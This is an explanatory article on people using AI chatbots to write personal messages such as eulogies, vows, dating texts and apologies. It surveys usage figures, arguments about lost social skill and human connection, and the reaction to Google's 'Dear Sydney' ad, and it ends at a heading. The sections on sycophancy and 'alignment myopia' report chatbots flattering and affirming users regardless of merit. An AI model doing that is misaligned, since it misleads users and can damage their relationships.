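# Using AI to Write and Speak for Us: Effects on Social Skills, Human Connection and Dependence

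## What people ask AI to say for them, and how often

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI suggests, edits or writes part of the message. The term covers everything from a phone keyboard correcting a typo to a chatbot writing an entire wedding speech. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have turned to chatbots for eulogies, apologies, dating messages and breakup texts, and some now ask one what to say before meeting someone in person. Critics think the habit weakens social skills and the ties between people, while defenders think it helps people communicate when they would otherwise have stayed silent.

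*ChatGPT use for wedding vows, eulogies stokes dispute over authenticity* (Zahn, 2023) describes how Tori McCun, a 31-year-old data management specialist, used ChatGPT to write a eulogy for her father, who died suddenly in June 2023. In her grief, she couldn't bring herself to write one. She told ChatGPT to ask her questions about him and answered with memories she and her siblings had come up with. ChatGPT turned these into a draft, which she adjusted and delivered to a glowing response. Her three sisters had misgivings beforehand and were still uneasy five months later. McCun said their concern was bringing "something so non-human" into such a human moment.

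The artist Olivia Tai collects people's secrets about using AI. In 2026 she put a box in a San Francisco park, with a sign saying that everyone has an AI secret, and invited passers-by to confess theirs. *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes some of the confessions. One person had AI write a breakup text, and another used it for a letter to a girlfriend's grandmother on her 80th birthday. A third wrote, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Tai has since put the box out at more than twelve stops around San Francisco and in Denver and New York, and had about 400 secrets by September, according to The News International's *Americans are revealing their AI secrets* (2026). The box attracts people who feel they have something to confess, so its contents can't be used to estimate how common these uses are or how guilty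 the average user feels.

People have long used words written by others. Public letter-writers composed for clients who could not write, politicians pay speechwriters, and greeting cards come with the sentiment already printed. In the French play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano writes words of love for another man. *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), another AP story, published by ABC News, quotes the dating coach Carey Gaynes as saying of Anthropic's chatbot, "Claude is the new Cyrano." People had to pay for the older kinds of help or ask a favour, so they mostly kept them for special occasions, whereas a chatbot will also write everyday messages, such as a text about who is picking up dinner.

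### From correction to delegation

The lightest use of AI is to correct what someone has already written. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, quotes a user with dyslexia and ADHD who no longer worries about emails because ChatGPT catches grammar mistakes and adjusts the tone to what the user wants. Other tools go further and suggest wording. The dating app Hinge offers AI conversation starters, and many email programs propose short replies that the user can send with one tap. People also use AI to write full drafts, which some rework and others send as they are.

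People also use chatbots to interpret messages and prepare for spoken conversations. The AP's reporting on dating found that the most common use was drafting messages to potential matches and interpreting their replies. Another Reddit user recommended ChatGPT for listing what to raise with a therapist and working out how to say it. *The AI-hooked younger generation is sourcing chatbot help even for in-person talks* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes young people relying on chatbots for face-to-face conversations as well as for texting.

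*Assistance* means using AI to correct, translate or comment on something the sender composes. *Delegation* means letting AI compose the message or decide what to say, so that the sender mostly approves it. A message's length and polish don't reliably show which was used. For example, tapping a three-word reply from a menu is delegation, while having AI translate a long letter the sender wrote in Portuguese is assistance. Many cases mix the two. McCun's eulogy combined her family's memories, ChatGPT's first draft and her own revisions. Melissa Buckley, a business owner whom Zahn also interviewed, had ChatGPT write a speech for her stepson's wedding video, then said the main points in her own words. She said it "really wasn't a shortcut", since the chatbot could only work with the details she gave it.

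*Social skill*, which critics fear for, is the learned ability to read other people, choose what to say, and handle conflict, embarrassment and repair (patching things up after a quarrel or blunder) without help. A chatbot can take over any part of this. It does the reading when it interprets a match's message, and some of the repair when it writes an apology. *Deskilling* is losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. Social skill may be several abilities, though. Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old dater in the AP's story, asks chatbots to help her start conversations on apps, which she finds hard, but she is comfortable starting them in person. Losing practice on apps would not necessarily make her worse at it in person.

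These uses all involve AI that writes to other people or coaches someone who is about to talk to them. Someone who sends a breakup text written by ChatGPT, for example, is still communicating with their ex. Talking to AI instead of other people raises a different worry, *displacement*, in which AI use takes the place of contact with people that would otherwise have happened. People may talk to a *companion chatbot*, which is designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant, or to a *general-purpose assistant* such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which handles many kinds of task. An evening spent telling ChatGPT about a breakup may replace a call to a friend, but it is not displacement if no friend would have answered.

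Dependence also means something narrower than heavy use. *Emotional dependence* is feeling a need for the AI's company or support, and distress when it is unavailable. *Problematic use* is use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. Researchers measure both by questionnaire, and someone who has AI polish forty emails a day may score low on each.

People who confide in ChatGPT usually ask it for help as well. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. One of the two researchers read 100 conversations per country in which the user was mainly expressing feelings or reflections, and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. A user in India described a long-distance relationship at length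 and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. The answer can shape what the user later says to the partner. *Sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not this is warranted, can therefore affect human relationships even when the AI writes none of the messages.

Public debate tends to treat three questions as one: how recipients react to AI-written messages, what happens to the sender's own skill, and whether AI use reduces contact with other people. The answers can differ. A grandmother who never learns that AI wrote her birthday letter may be delighted with it, while the sender may have learned nothing from sending it. If she finds out, the letter loses some of its *effort signal*, the evidence of care that a recipient sees in the effort behind a message. Scott Claessens, who runs experiments on how people judge AI users, told the AP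 that effort shows "you're invested in the relationship". He and Tai both made exceptions for people with dyslexia and for couples without a shared native language.

### How common it is

The largest count comes from OpenAI's own records. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier on a sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. According to Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, the sample held 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and 28% of them dealt with writing. The share fell from roughly 35% in mid-2024 to about 24% a year later, as people used ChatGPT more to look things up.

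Much of that writing was help with existing text. Editing or critiquing text that the user supplied made up 10.6% of all conversations and translation another 4.5%, compared with 8% for "personal writing or communication" produced from a prompt. The distinction between editing and producing text is rough, because a request to turn two angry sentences into a gracious apology may well count as editing. De Vynck points out in *ChatGPT’s most searched* that the personal category includes help with emails and social media posts, so a complaint to a landlord would count as well as a love letter.

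Conversations about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, and games and role-play, which included treating the chatbot as a girlfriend, made up 0.4%. ChatGPT handled over 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so if the same shares held for messages, about 200 million a day were for personal writing and 50 million were about relationships and reflection. The sample left out business accounts and users under 18. It also could not include companion apps, other companies' chatbots or the tools inside dating apps, where much of this use takes place.

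Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same topic categories to the chat histories their volunteers donated and got a similar figure for writing, 21.5%, with personal writing most common in Nigeria. The volunteers do paid online piecework and two thirds of them are men, so the results describe that group and not the four countries. Over three years, the share of conversations that gave ChatGPT a task did not grow, but the share that were expressive rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth. This last figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 1.9%, which measures a topic rather than a manner of talking. For example, a frightened question about a new prescription is health by topic and can be expression by manner.

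One heavy user can add thousands of messages to a usage record but only one response to a survey. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April 2026 poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, found that 20% had used AI to write an email to someone, while 52% had not and would not consider it. YouGov also asked those who write with AI how they do it, a question it had put to a similar sample in August 2025.

| Use, among people who write with AI | YouGov, August 2025 | YouGov, April 2026 |
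|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 50% | 51% |
| Doing research | 47% | 51% |
| Rewording specific sentences or phrases | 48% | 45% |
| Writing parts of documents or messages | 35% | 38% |
| Revising whole documents or messages | 33% | 32% |
| Writing whole texts that the user edits and sends | 18% | 22% |
| Writing whole texts that the user sends unedited | 8% | 14% |

The last row shows the most complete delegation to AI. About 41% of adults in the 2026 poll said they ever write with AI, so the 14% in that row are around 6% of all adults. The question covers work documents as well as messages to friends. The rise from 8% to 14% may be real, but each figure is based on a few hundred people, so the margin of error is wider than the 3.9 points YouGov gives for the full sample.

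About a third of Americans used AI for help with writing emails, according to a July 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by Cheddar. That is higher than YouGov's 20%, but the poll came nine months earlier, so growth cannot explain the gap. The wording probably does, since "helping to write" includes people who only want their grammar checked. A 2025 Brookings survey cited in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* found that 16% used language models for communication or social media.

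In a British survey of 2,000 adults, about one in eight said they had used AI to help write sentimental messages in their Christmas cards, according to TechRadar's *1 in 8 Brits have used AI to write their Christmas cards*. The article's estimate of 8.3 million people is likely too high, because it is closer to one in eight of the whole population, including children, than to one in eight adults. The question was about help, so some respondents may have used AI for only a single rhyme.

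Dating has the most surveys and the widest range of results, and companies that sell dating services paid for most of the surveys. Match, which owns a dating site, runs a yearly study of American singles called Singles in America, and worked with Kinsey Institute researchers on the 2025 edition. The previous edition found that 6% of daters used AI in their dating lives, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Releases 13th Annual ‘Singles in America’ Study*. The 2025 edition found that 26% did, and nearly half of Generation Z, which Global Dating Insights' *Use of AI in Online Dating Surges 300%* presented as a 333% increase. The 26% includes people who used AI to write messages, polish a profile or screen matches, so the share who let AI speak for them must be smaller.

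The figure is higher still when the question covers any use of AI in dating. Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey* (2026) reports that a matchmaking company polled 1,008 singles in February 2026 and found that 54% had used AI for some aspect of dating, including planning dates and analyzing chats. Other figures measure willingness to use AI, which headlines easily misreport as actual use. Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* (2026) reports that, of about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39, 64% "can see" AI helping their dating journey, 27% by keeping a conversation going and 26% by starting one.

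Only a minority of people use AI as a listener, too, and estimates again vary with the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. The Next Web (2026) reported from the same survey that 4% used them for companionship. In YouGov's April poll, 14% said they had *ever* chatted with AI for companionship. In a survey by Elon University and the Washington Post, 27% took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots, which could include practical questions such as what to wear to a funeral. It is also unclear what group the 27% is a share of. The News International describes the group as American adults online, while Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, describes interviews with 4,000 adults from which the pollsters drew a sample of 1,000 regular AI users.

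Younger people report turning to AI more for friendship and advice. One in five Americans under 30 told YouGov (2026) in June that they had had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot. Kim also cites a recruitment service's survey of 1,110 young Korean job seekers, in which 31% said they take a problem first to a friend, 26% to generative AI and 18% to family. The American singles in Match Group's survey favored friends and family over AI much more strongly. For deeper personal advice, 60% turned to friends, 60% to family and 20% to AI.

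Every survey figure here may also be somewhat low because people under-report what they are ashamed of. Danielle Hass, who ran experiments on AI-written personal messages, told the AP that "everyone felt guilty" about using them, whether or not they had used AI before.

### How researchers test for effects

Counting users does not show how AI affects them. Suppose a survey finds a *correlation* between confiding in chatbots and loneliness, meaning that people who confide in chatbots tend to be lonelier than people who don't. Using the chatbot may have made them lonely, they may have turned to it because they were already lonely, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may have caused both.

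*Random assignment* deals with the problem by assigning people to groups by chance. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, included a randomized trial in which some participants got daily prompts for personal conversations with ChatGPT, some got prompts for non-personal ones, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Lonely people should land in each group in roughly equal numbers, so a difference between the groups at the end is hard to attribute to differences between participants at the start. A *control group* goes without the thing being tested, or gets a neutral substitute, to show what would have happened anyway. In a *deactivation experiment*, randomly chosen users of a technology give it up for a time.

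The OpenAI and MIT study was a randomised trial, but it also sorted participants into tenths by how much they used ChatGPT. Participants chose how much to use it, so any difference between heavy and light users is a correlation. Readers of such trials often miss that random assignment supports causal conclusions only about groups assigned at random.

*Effect size* measures how big a difference is. Researchers usually calculate it by dividing the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the chatbot group averages 2 points higher than the control group, the effect size is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, which researchers usually call small. With this effect size, a person picked at random from the chatbot group would be lonelier than one picked from the control group about 56% of the time,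 compared with 50% if there were no effect. A large study can detect an effect of this size with great confidence, so statistical significance doesn't show whether the effect matters much in anyone's life.

*Preregistration* means that researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Without it, they can test many things and report only the results that came out significant. At the usual 5% significance threshold, twenty comparisons where no real difference exists will produce one false positive on average. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found several gender differences in what people discuss with ChatGPT, including more personal writing by women in Brazil. These were significant in an ordinary test, but none remained so after correction for the number of comparisons.

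Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 users' first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart, and found that the expressive share of their conversations had risen by 13.7 percentage points. Because the study followed the same users, the rise can't be due to more expressive people joining. Without a trial, though, other causes remain possible, including changes in the users' lives or in the product, since OpenAI replaced the underlying models more than once in those years.

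## Why delegation might weaken skill and connection, and the replies

Critics give five main reasons to think that delegating messages to AI, or confiding in chatbots, weakens social skill or human connection. The reasons are independent of one another.

### Lost practice

People learn social skills largely by trying, failing and repairing the damage. A teenager who apologises clumsily sees a friend's face fall and does better next time. If a chatbot writes the apology, the teenager has no attempt of their own to learn from. This suggests that people who delegate often will lose social skill or never acquire it.

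The philosopher Shannon Vallor generalized this argument in 2015 under the name *moral deskilling*. As *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains, Vallor thinks people acquire virtues much as they acquire practical skills, through repeated practice and suitable feedback. A technology that reduces either one puts its users' moral skills at risk. One of her examples is the robot caregiver. Nurses learn how to comfort patients by talking to them, touching them and sensing how they feel, and they would have fewer chances to learn if robots did this work. Vallor would accept robots that took over exhausting tasks and left nurses free to care for patients. By the same reasoning, a couple might lose practice that matters if a chatbot wrote their wedding vows, but not if it only planned the seating.

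*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI that handles people's communication. The practices at risk include making requests and promises, repairing breakdowns and holding one another accountable. People build trust through these practices, so the harm would extend beyond the person who delegates. Ess (2025), an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, includes empathy and moral judgment among the capacities that need practice.

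But people don't miss some of the skills that tools make unnecessary. Robbins and Blundell (2026), in *Losing Our Voice?*, share the worry about deskilling, but they grant that some losses may not matter. Their example is that most people once knew ten or twenty phone numbers by heart and no longer do. They think self-expression is different because human social life depends on it. That is plausible for self-expression as a whole, but less so for every form of it. For example, someone who can no longer write a formal letter of condolence may still be good at comforting a widow in person.

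People can also learn from using these tools. Michelle Albert, a Seattle woman interviewed for the WIRED article *Here Comes the Bride, With AI-Generated Wedding Vows*, asked ChatGPT for vows, expecting something funny. The result was sweet but generic, and it prompted her to start writing her own. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who attend to their own character and judgment may turn a loss of technical skills into a gain in humanistic ones. That is less reassuring for personal messages, where the skills at risk, such as apologising, are already humanistic.

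In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues, contrary to Vallor, that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. If he is right, a study that tests individuals before and after they use ChatGPT could miss much of the harm.

It is also unclear how much practice delegation removes. Someone who delegates ten texts a week may still have a hundred conversations without help, and those may be enough to maintain the skill. The risk looks greater for people who delegate the conversations they find hardest, since they already get little practice at those.

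### Effort as a signal of care

Recipients can't see directly whether a sender cares, so they judge by what the sender does. A thoughtful letter is good evidence because it takes time and thought, which people who care are more willing to give. With AI, anyone can produce such a letter in a minute, so it gives the recipient less reason to think the sender cares.

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) bases its version of this argument on signalling theory. The economist Michael Spence introduced the theory in 1973 to explain, for example, why people benefit from a degree in a field they are unlikely to work in. Finishing the degree shows employers that they are capable. A signal is credible only if people who lack the quality it indicates would not find it worth sending, so effort alone is not enough.

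An example with invented numbers shows how much AI can weaken a thoughtful letter as a signal of care. Suppose a woman has just lost her job, and 100 of her 200 friends care about her. Without AI, 90% of the friends who care and 30% of those who don't would write her a thoughtful letter. With AI, those rates rise to 95% and 80%.

| | Letters from the 100 who care | Letters from the 100 who don't | Chance that a letter's sender cares |
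|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 90 | 30 | 90 ÷ 120 = 75% |
| With AI | 95 | 80 | 95 ÷ 175 = about 54% |

Before the recipient opens any letter, the chance that a given friend cares is 50%. A letter used to raise that chance to 75%, but now raises it to about 54%. A letter written without AI raises it by the same amount, because she can't tell it from the others.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) finds a similar problem in a mathematical model of recommendation letters. A professor knows whether a student is strong or typical, but an employer does not. AI reduces the professor's effort in writing a strong letter from 4 units to 1. Strong letters become so easy to write that, in the new equilibrium, the employer takes one into account only a sixth of the time. Students get fewer jobs, and the professor is worse off than before AI existed. The professor would gain by promising not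 to use AI but can't make the promise believable.

An apology has to show understanding as well as effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that even a heartfelt apology fails if it gets the offence wrong, and that accuracy isn't enough if the apology seems careless. A detailed apology used to be evidence that the person had thought through what they did and why it hurt. Now someone who hasn't thought about it can send the same text by using a chatbot.

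In InsideHook's *The "Agony" or ChatGPT* (2026), David Murray, who runs the Professional Speechwriters Association, says of wedding speeches, "The more agony goes in, the more beauty comes out." He says families who ask a brother-in-law to speak want him to sit and think hard about the couple. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) warns of a race in which everyone has to express more and more warmth to have the effect a plain message once had.

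Some of the best evidence that AI can make writing useless as a signal comes from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models were in wide use, raising this score by one standard deviation helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals, since tailoring predicted that the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

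Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. These two figures come from a model, not from observed hiring. The site also brings together strangers who know little else about each other, and written signals matter most in that situation.

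Friends can also show they care in ways that AI doesn't make easier, such as driving four hours to a funeral or sitting with someone in hospital. Personal details in a letter can be evidence of care too. In the example above, suppose that 60% of the letters from friends who care mention something only a close friend would remember, compared with 10% of the others. That makes 57 letters from friends who care and 8 from friends who don't, so a letter with such a detail is about 88% likely to come from someone who cares. These details become weaker evidence if senders give the chatbot years of old messages to draw on.

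Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept much of this reply. They argue that a signal becomes uninformative if AI makes it equally easy for everyone to send, but remains somewhat informative if AI only halves the effort for both groups. Talking face to face also lets people ask questions and check whether the other person understands. In long relationships, people have years of evidence and need less proof. The argument is therefore most convincing for dating apps and new acquaintances, and least convincing for old friends and spouses.

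### Whose words they are

Robbins and Blundell object to delegation even when the message works. They argue that communication conveys the desires, emotions and views of whoever is communicating. AI has none of these, so a person who has ChatGPT write a love letter has replaced communication with something that only resembles it, even if the letter makes the recipient happy. They compare this to a man who sends his mother to apologise to his partner because she is better at it. The mother could at least be sorry for how she raised him, but an algorithm has nothing to be sorry for.

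They also argue that people can't escape the harm by refusing to use AI, because they can't avoid receiving AI-written messages. They expect three effects:

- **Distrust:** recipients start to wonder whether the person who signed a love letter wrote it.
- **Devaluation:** sincere messages count for less because recipients doubt them too, much as perfect fakes lower the price of luxury goods.
- **Discouragement:** people stop trying. One of the two writers has a partner who writes her cheesy poems and would never use AI. They imagine a less stubborn man who gives up writing his own because everyone else's are now better.

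In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) reaches a narrower conclusion through an invented couple, Jamie and Kia. During an argument, Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, sends her its replies, and wins her over. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could. Battisti doesn't think low effort makes this wrong, since some people apologise easily without doing anything wrong. He doesn't think secrecy fully explains the problem either, because Kia might still mind if Jamie told her.

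Battisti's explanation is that partners owe each other some things where only the result matters, and others that they have to do themselves. A man who is bad at mowing the lawn can pay a gardener to do it. But if his partner's sister dies, he can't pay a psychologist to console her in his place, even though the psychologist would do it better, because she wants comfort from him. Battisti puts apologies in the same category because the person apologising has to do the thinking and feeling that produce the apology, and it has to fit the person their partner knows.

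Quinn White, a Harvard philosopher who studies the ethics of love, takes a different view of wedding vows. "What makes it mine to say is that I say it," he says in *Here Comes the Bride, With AI-Generated Wedding Vows*, adding that sameness isn't always bad in a ritual. Couples have married for centuries with words that neither of them wrote. *Rituals and Machines* describes a similar idea in Confucian ethics, where people become better partly by following their community's set forms of conduct. Following these forms well still takes judgment, because people have to adapt them to the relationship and the occasion.

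One reply is that the lack of a human author is not the main thing wrong with handing emotional writing to AI. The writer Ted Chiang, quoted in The Bullshit Machines, says that "I'm sorry" is valuable if the speaker is sincere, although countless people have said it before. Institutions have also long sent sympathetic letters with no single author. Prindle Institute (2023) discusses a university that used ChatGPT for a letter to its campus, and notes that staff normally draft such letters from similar ones and pass them round for light editing.

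White's view exposes a weak step in Robbins and Blundell's argument. They are right that ChatGPT isn't sorry, but Jamie may be, and Jamie chose to send the words. Robbins and Blundell also argue that AI can't be a co-author because it can't take responsibility for a text. The sender can take responsibility, and so is arguably the only author.

The reply works better for vows than for apologies, because a vow can be the same for every couple, while a good apology depends on what happened. In *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, Lavazza (2025) defends a middle case in which Jamie uses AI to apologise to Kia, but keeps refining the prompt, edits the results and finds words that were missing before. In *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, Battisti (2025) answers that Kia still can't tell which parts came from Jamie. He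 concedes that she might suspend judgment and see whether Jamie learns to apologise better over time. He also accepts using AI to translate, correct typos and check whether a passage might be misunderstood.

The predictions about people who abstain from using AI are less certain. Robbins and Blundell admit that human writing might become more valuable, as homemade biscuits did once factories made perfect ones, although they expect people to have AI imitate its flaws. General distrust had not set in by early 2025, when *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reported that people still formed overly positive impressions of others from their messages.

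### Less contact with people

A chatbot that listens or gives advice could also reduce how often people talk to one another, by replacing some conversations they would have had with a friend or relative. Chatbots are available at any hour and can discuss the same problem as often as the user wants. People also have limited time, and someone who has just talked a problem through with a chatbot has less need to raise it with anyone else.

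Delegation can weaken connection even when the user is trying to maintain a relationship. Battisti compares asking ChatGPT what to say to a partner with asking a friend. The chatbot is always available and unlikely to refuse, so people may turn to it far more often than they would bother a friend. Each time they do, the friend may miss a chance to hear how things are going. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that the chatbot format is partly to blame, because fluent, sympathetic conversation leads people to hand over intimacy and judgment.

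*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a Google team's review of earlier research, extends the worry to whole communities. Disasters and public tragedies have often brought people together in grief or anger. If many people work through those feelings privately with AI, they may be less likely to support one another or to press for change.

One reply is that time with a chatbot need not reduce time with people. It may replace television, scrolling or lying awake at night. Chatbots can also lead to more contact with people, for example when someone uses one to rehearse a conversation they have been putting off. Albert used ChatGPT to work out how to tell people she loved that there was no room for them at her smaller wedding. Denton and colleagues themselves cite research in which practising a difficult conversation with AI made people more confident in the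 real one.

The two sides disagree about what users would have done without AI, so a trial that took AI away for two weeks is especially relevant.

### When people start to seem like hard work

Chatbots could damage relationships even if people saw each other as often as before. People come to expect the treatment they are used to. They can get understanding from a chatbot with almost no effort, and it makes few demands. Friends and partners disagree, answer late and have needs of their own. People who spend a lot of time with chatbots may therefore start to find human relationships tiring or disappointing, and withdraw from them.

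Denton and colleagues make this argument and partly blame how companies train chatbots. Developers often train models on people's ratings of individual replies. A soothing reply gets a high rating even if it harms the person's marriage over the next year. They call this focus on immediate satisfaction *alignment myopia*. They fear that constant affirmation will make human relationships feel "disproportionately effortful" and leave people less able to tolerate disagreement or delayed reassurance. They also cite research in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

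The same worry arose over voice assistants. *Rituals and Machines* recounts the suggestion that children would become rude because Alexa and Siri obey them whether or not they ask politely. Both arguments assume that habits formed with machines carry over to people, which is far from certain. People already expect different things from different relationships. For example, someone who sees a therapist doesn't usually expect the same one-sided attention from their spouse.

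A second reply is that chatbots don't have to be so agreeable. If training on immediate ratings causes the problem, developers can train models differently, as Denton and colleagues recommend. A chatbot could ask how the other person might see the quarrel, or suggest phoning them. The objection would then apply to particular products rather than to confiding in AI in general. Companies may be slow to make the change, though, because users tend to like being agreed with.

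### The case from access

All five arguments compare using AI with writing or talking for oneself, but without AI many people would say nothing, or say it badly. Blashki (2026), in *Don't let AI give your eulogy*, urges people to write their own speeches and vows, but he calls AI a "lifeline" for people with dyslexia, those writing in a second or third language, and those under great stress. Tori McCun, who used ChatGPT for her father's eulogy, was in the last group. The entrepreneur Ben Hart put off writing a toast for his mother's wedding, took the microphone with nothing prepared and went blank. He later started a company that sells AI-written toasts, so he has a commercial interest in the story, but many people will recognise the fear of going blank.

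Social anxiety can keep people from talking at all. Denton and colleagues think AI may be especially useful to anxious people and to people in places where seeking mental-health care is stigmatized. Battisti also concedes that an insecure partner who uses ChatGPT to face an argument may show more commitment than one who always walks away.

Judging care by effort is also unfair to people who care but find it hard to write. In the example of the 200 friends, ten who care write nothing when there is no AI. Some may have dyslexia, and others may be grieving themselves. The woman who lost her job hears nothing from 80 friends in all, so based on the numbers she should think each of them only 12.5% likely to care. That estimate is too low for the ten who do care, five of whom write when AI is available.

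The case for using AI is strongest when it only assists, because the sender still decides what to say. Delegation may also be worthwhile when the person would otherwise say nothing, as when grief makes a eulogy impossible to write. Habitual delegation is harder to defend. Someone who delegates every message in a new language may get their meaning across but miss the practice they need to communicate without help later.

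Many users have no such difficulty. Sarah Roth told InsideHook that she used most of ChatGPT's draft for her sister's wedding speech, though she isn't shy and considers herself good with words. She thought of building the speech around her sister's dog, and she stands by the result. But she worries that she now relies on ChatGPT too heavily because it is so easy.

The spread of AI writing help can hurt even the people who need it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo imagine a student in a country without a working system of academic credentials. A thoughtful email to a foreign professor used to show ability and motivation, and could win the student a mentor. Once anyone can produce that email with a short prompt, the professor has less reason to answer it. This hurts the student more than it would hurt one from a famous university, who has other ways to prove herself.

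### What a study could check

No experiment can show whether an AI-written vow counts as communication, because that depends on what communication is. The other claims are predictions about skill, judgment or behaviour, and each needs its own kind of test.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | After months of delegation, people write and talk less well without AI than similar people who did not delegate | No difference without AI, or better performance by those who used it |
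| Effort signal | Recipients who know about the AI think the sender cares less, but personal details reduce the penalty | Recipients judge the sender the same way however little effort the message took |
| Authorship | Recipients object even if the sender worked hard on the prompt and edits; people who avoid AI also meet more distrust and write less | Recipients accept words the sender chose and meant; people who avoid AI write as much as before, and others trust them as much |
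| Displacement | People who give up chatbots spend more time with others | Contact stays the same or falls |
| Changed expectations | Regular users become less patient and less satisfied with friends and partners, even if they see them as often | Patience and satisfaction hold steady, or improve after practice with AI |

The lost-practice argument is the easiest to test badly, because a study that lets people keep using AI measures how well they write with help, and they may write very well even if their own skill has declined. In *Delegating Before Learning*, Ren and Cho (2026) model how students write emails with and without AI. They predict that heavy delegators will still recognise a good email but become less able to write one. To test this, researchers would have to ask students to both judge and write emails without a chatbot.

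## What advertisements promise and how viewers responded

People who have dyslexia, are grieving or are writing in a second language have the strongest case for AI help, but they rarely appear in ads for it. The best-known ads show people who could manage without AI but would like to skip some effort or awkwardness. Several drew angry reactions, and Google took one off its Olympics schedule after a week.

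### "Dear Sydney"

Google made "Dear Sydney" for the 2024 Olympics to promote its chatbot, Gemini. In the ad, a father says his young daughter, a keen runner, idolises the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone and wants to send her a fan letter. He says he is pretty good with words, but this has to be just right, so he turns to Gemini. *Google’s Olympics ad was designed to be uplifting* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes his prompt, which asks for a letter telling McLaughlin-Levrone how inspiring she is and mentioning that his daughter plans to break the hurdler's world record one day. He adds a message from the girl, "She says sorry, not sorry," and Gemini writes the letter.

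The girl tells her father what she feels, he turns it into a prompt, and Gemini generates the words. Only the cheeky line about the record in the prompt clearly comes from her.

Most critics objected on the girl's behalf. Shelly Palmer, a media professor at Syracuse University, wrote that the father was teaching her to rely on AI for a "critical human skill" instead of helping her use her own words. Axios' *Google Olympics ad sparks new ire over generative AI* quotes the NPR podcast host Linda Holmes, who told parents, "Sit down with your kid and write the letter with them!" In Marketing Brew's *Google’s “Dear Sydney” ad was a misstep* (2024), Amy Chen of the branding agency Siegel+Gale said the girl already had something to say to her hero but got no chance to work out how to say it. Chen would have cast an experienced adult instead.

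This is the argument from lost practice, and it is stronger for a child, who may never learn a skill that her father already has. But one fan letter is very little practice to lose, so the objection matters mainly if families follow the ad's example and keep using AI for later letters.

Other critics disliked the idea that a child's letter needs polishing. Stephanie Spicer, president of the ad agency Luquire, told Marketing Brew that the ad treats people's own words and feelings as less important than a "polished" result. A Reddit user said McLaughlin-Levrone would surely have forgiven spelling and grammar mistakes. In a child's letter, mistakes may even help convey effort, because they show that the child wrote it.

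Palmer's blog carried a note saying that he had used generative AI models to help create it. This is less hypocritical than it sounds, because a professor getting help with an argument he has already worked out is in a different position from a child still learning to put feelings into words.

Google replied that it wanted to show how Gemini could provide "a starting point, thought starter, or early draft" for writing. Axios reported that some viewers defended the ad on the same grounds, because Gemini presents the letter as a "draft to get you started". *Google’s Gemini Olympics ad is the very worst way to sell AI*, in Tom's Guide, countered that nobody in the ad writes anything and that viewers see only Gemini's text. People do commonly use chatbots the way Google described, but the ad left out the part where a person takes over. A version in which the girl crossed out half the draft and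 added her own jokes would have matched the company's description much better.

On August 2, 2024, Google said that its Gemini ad had "tested well before airing" but that it would drop the ad from its Olympics rotation because of the feedback (Webster, 2024, *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt*). The ad stayed on YouTube with comments turned off. Google did not apologise (Axios, 2024, *Google yanks Olympics ad about AI-drafted fan letter*). Its marketing chief, Lorraine Twohill, had earlier praised the ad on LinkedIn as a "beautiful example" of technology bringing people closer to their dreams. According to Marketing Brew, the measurement company iSpot estimated that Google spent $2.7 million showing the ad on television up to August 1.

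### How much of the public disliked it

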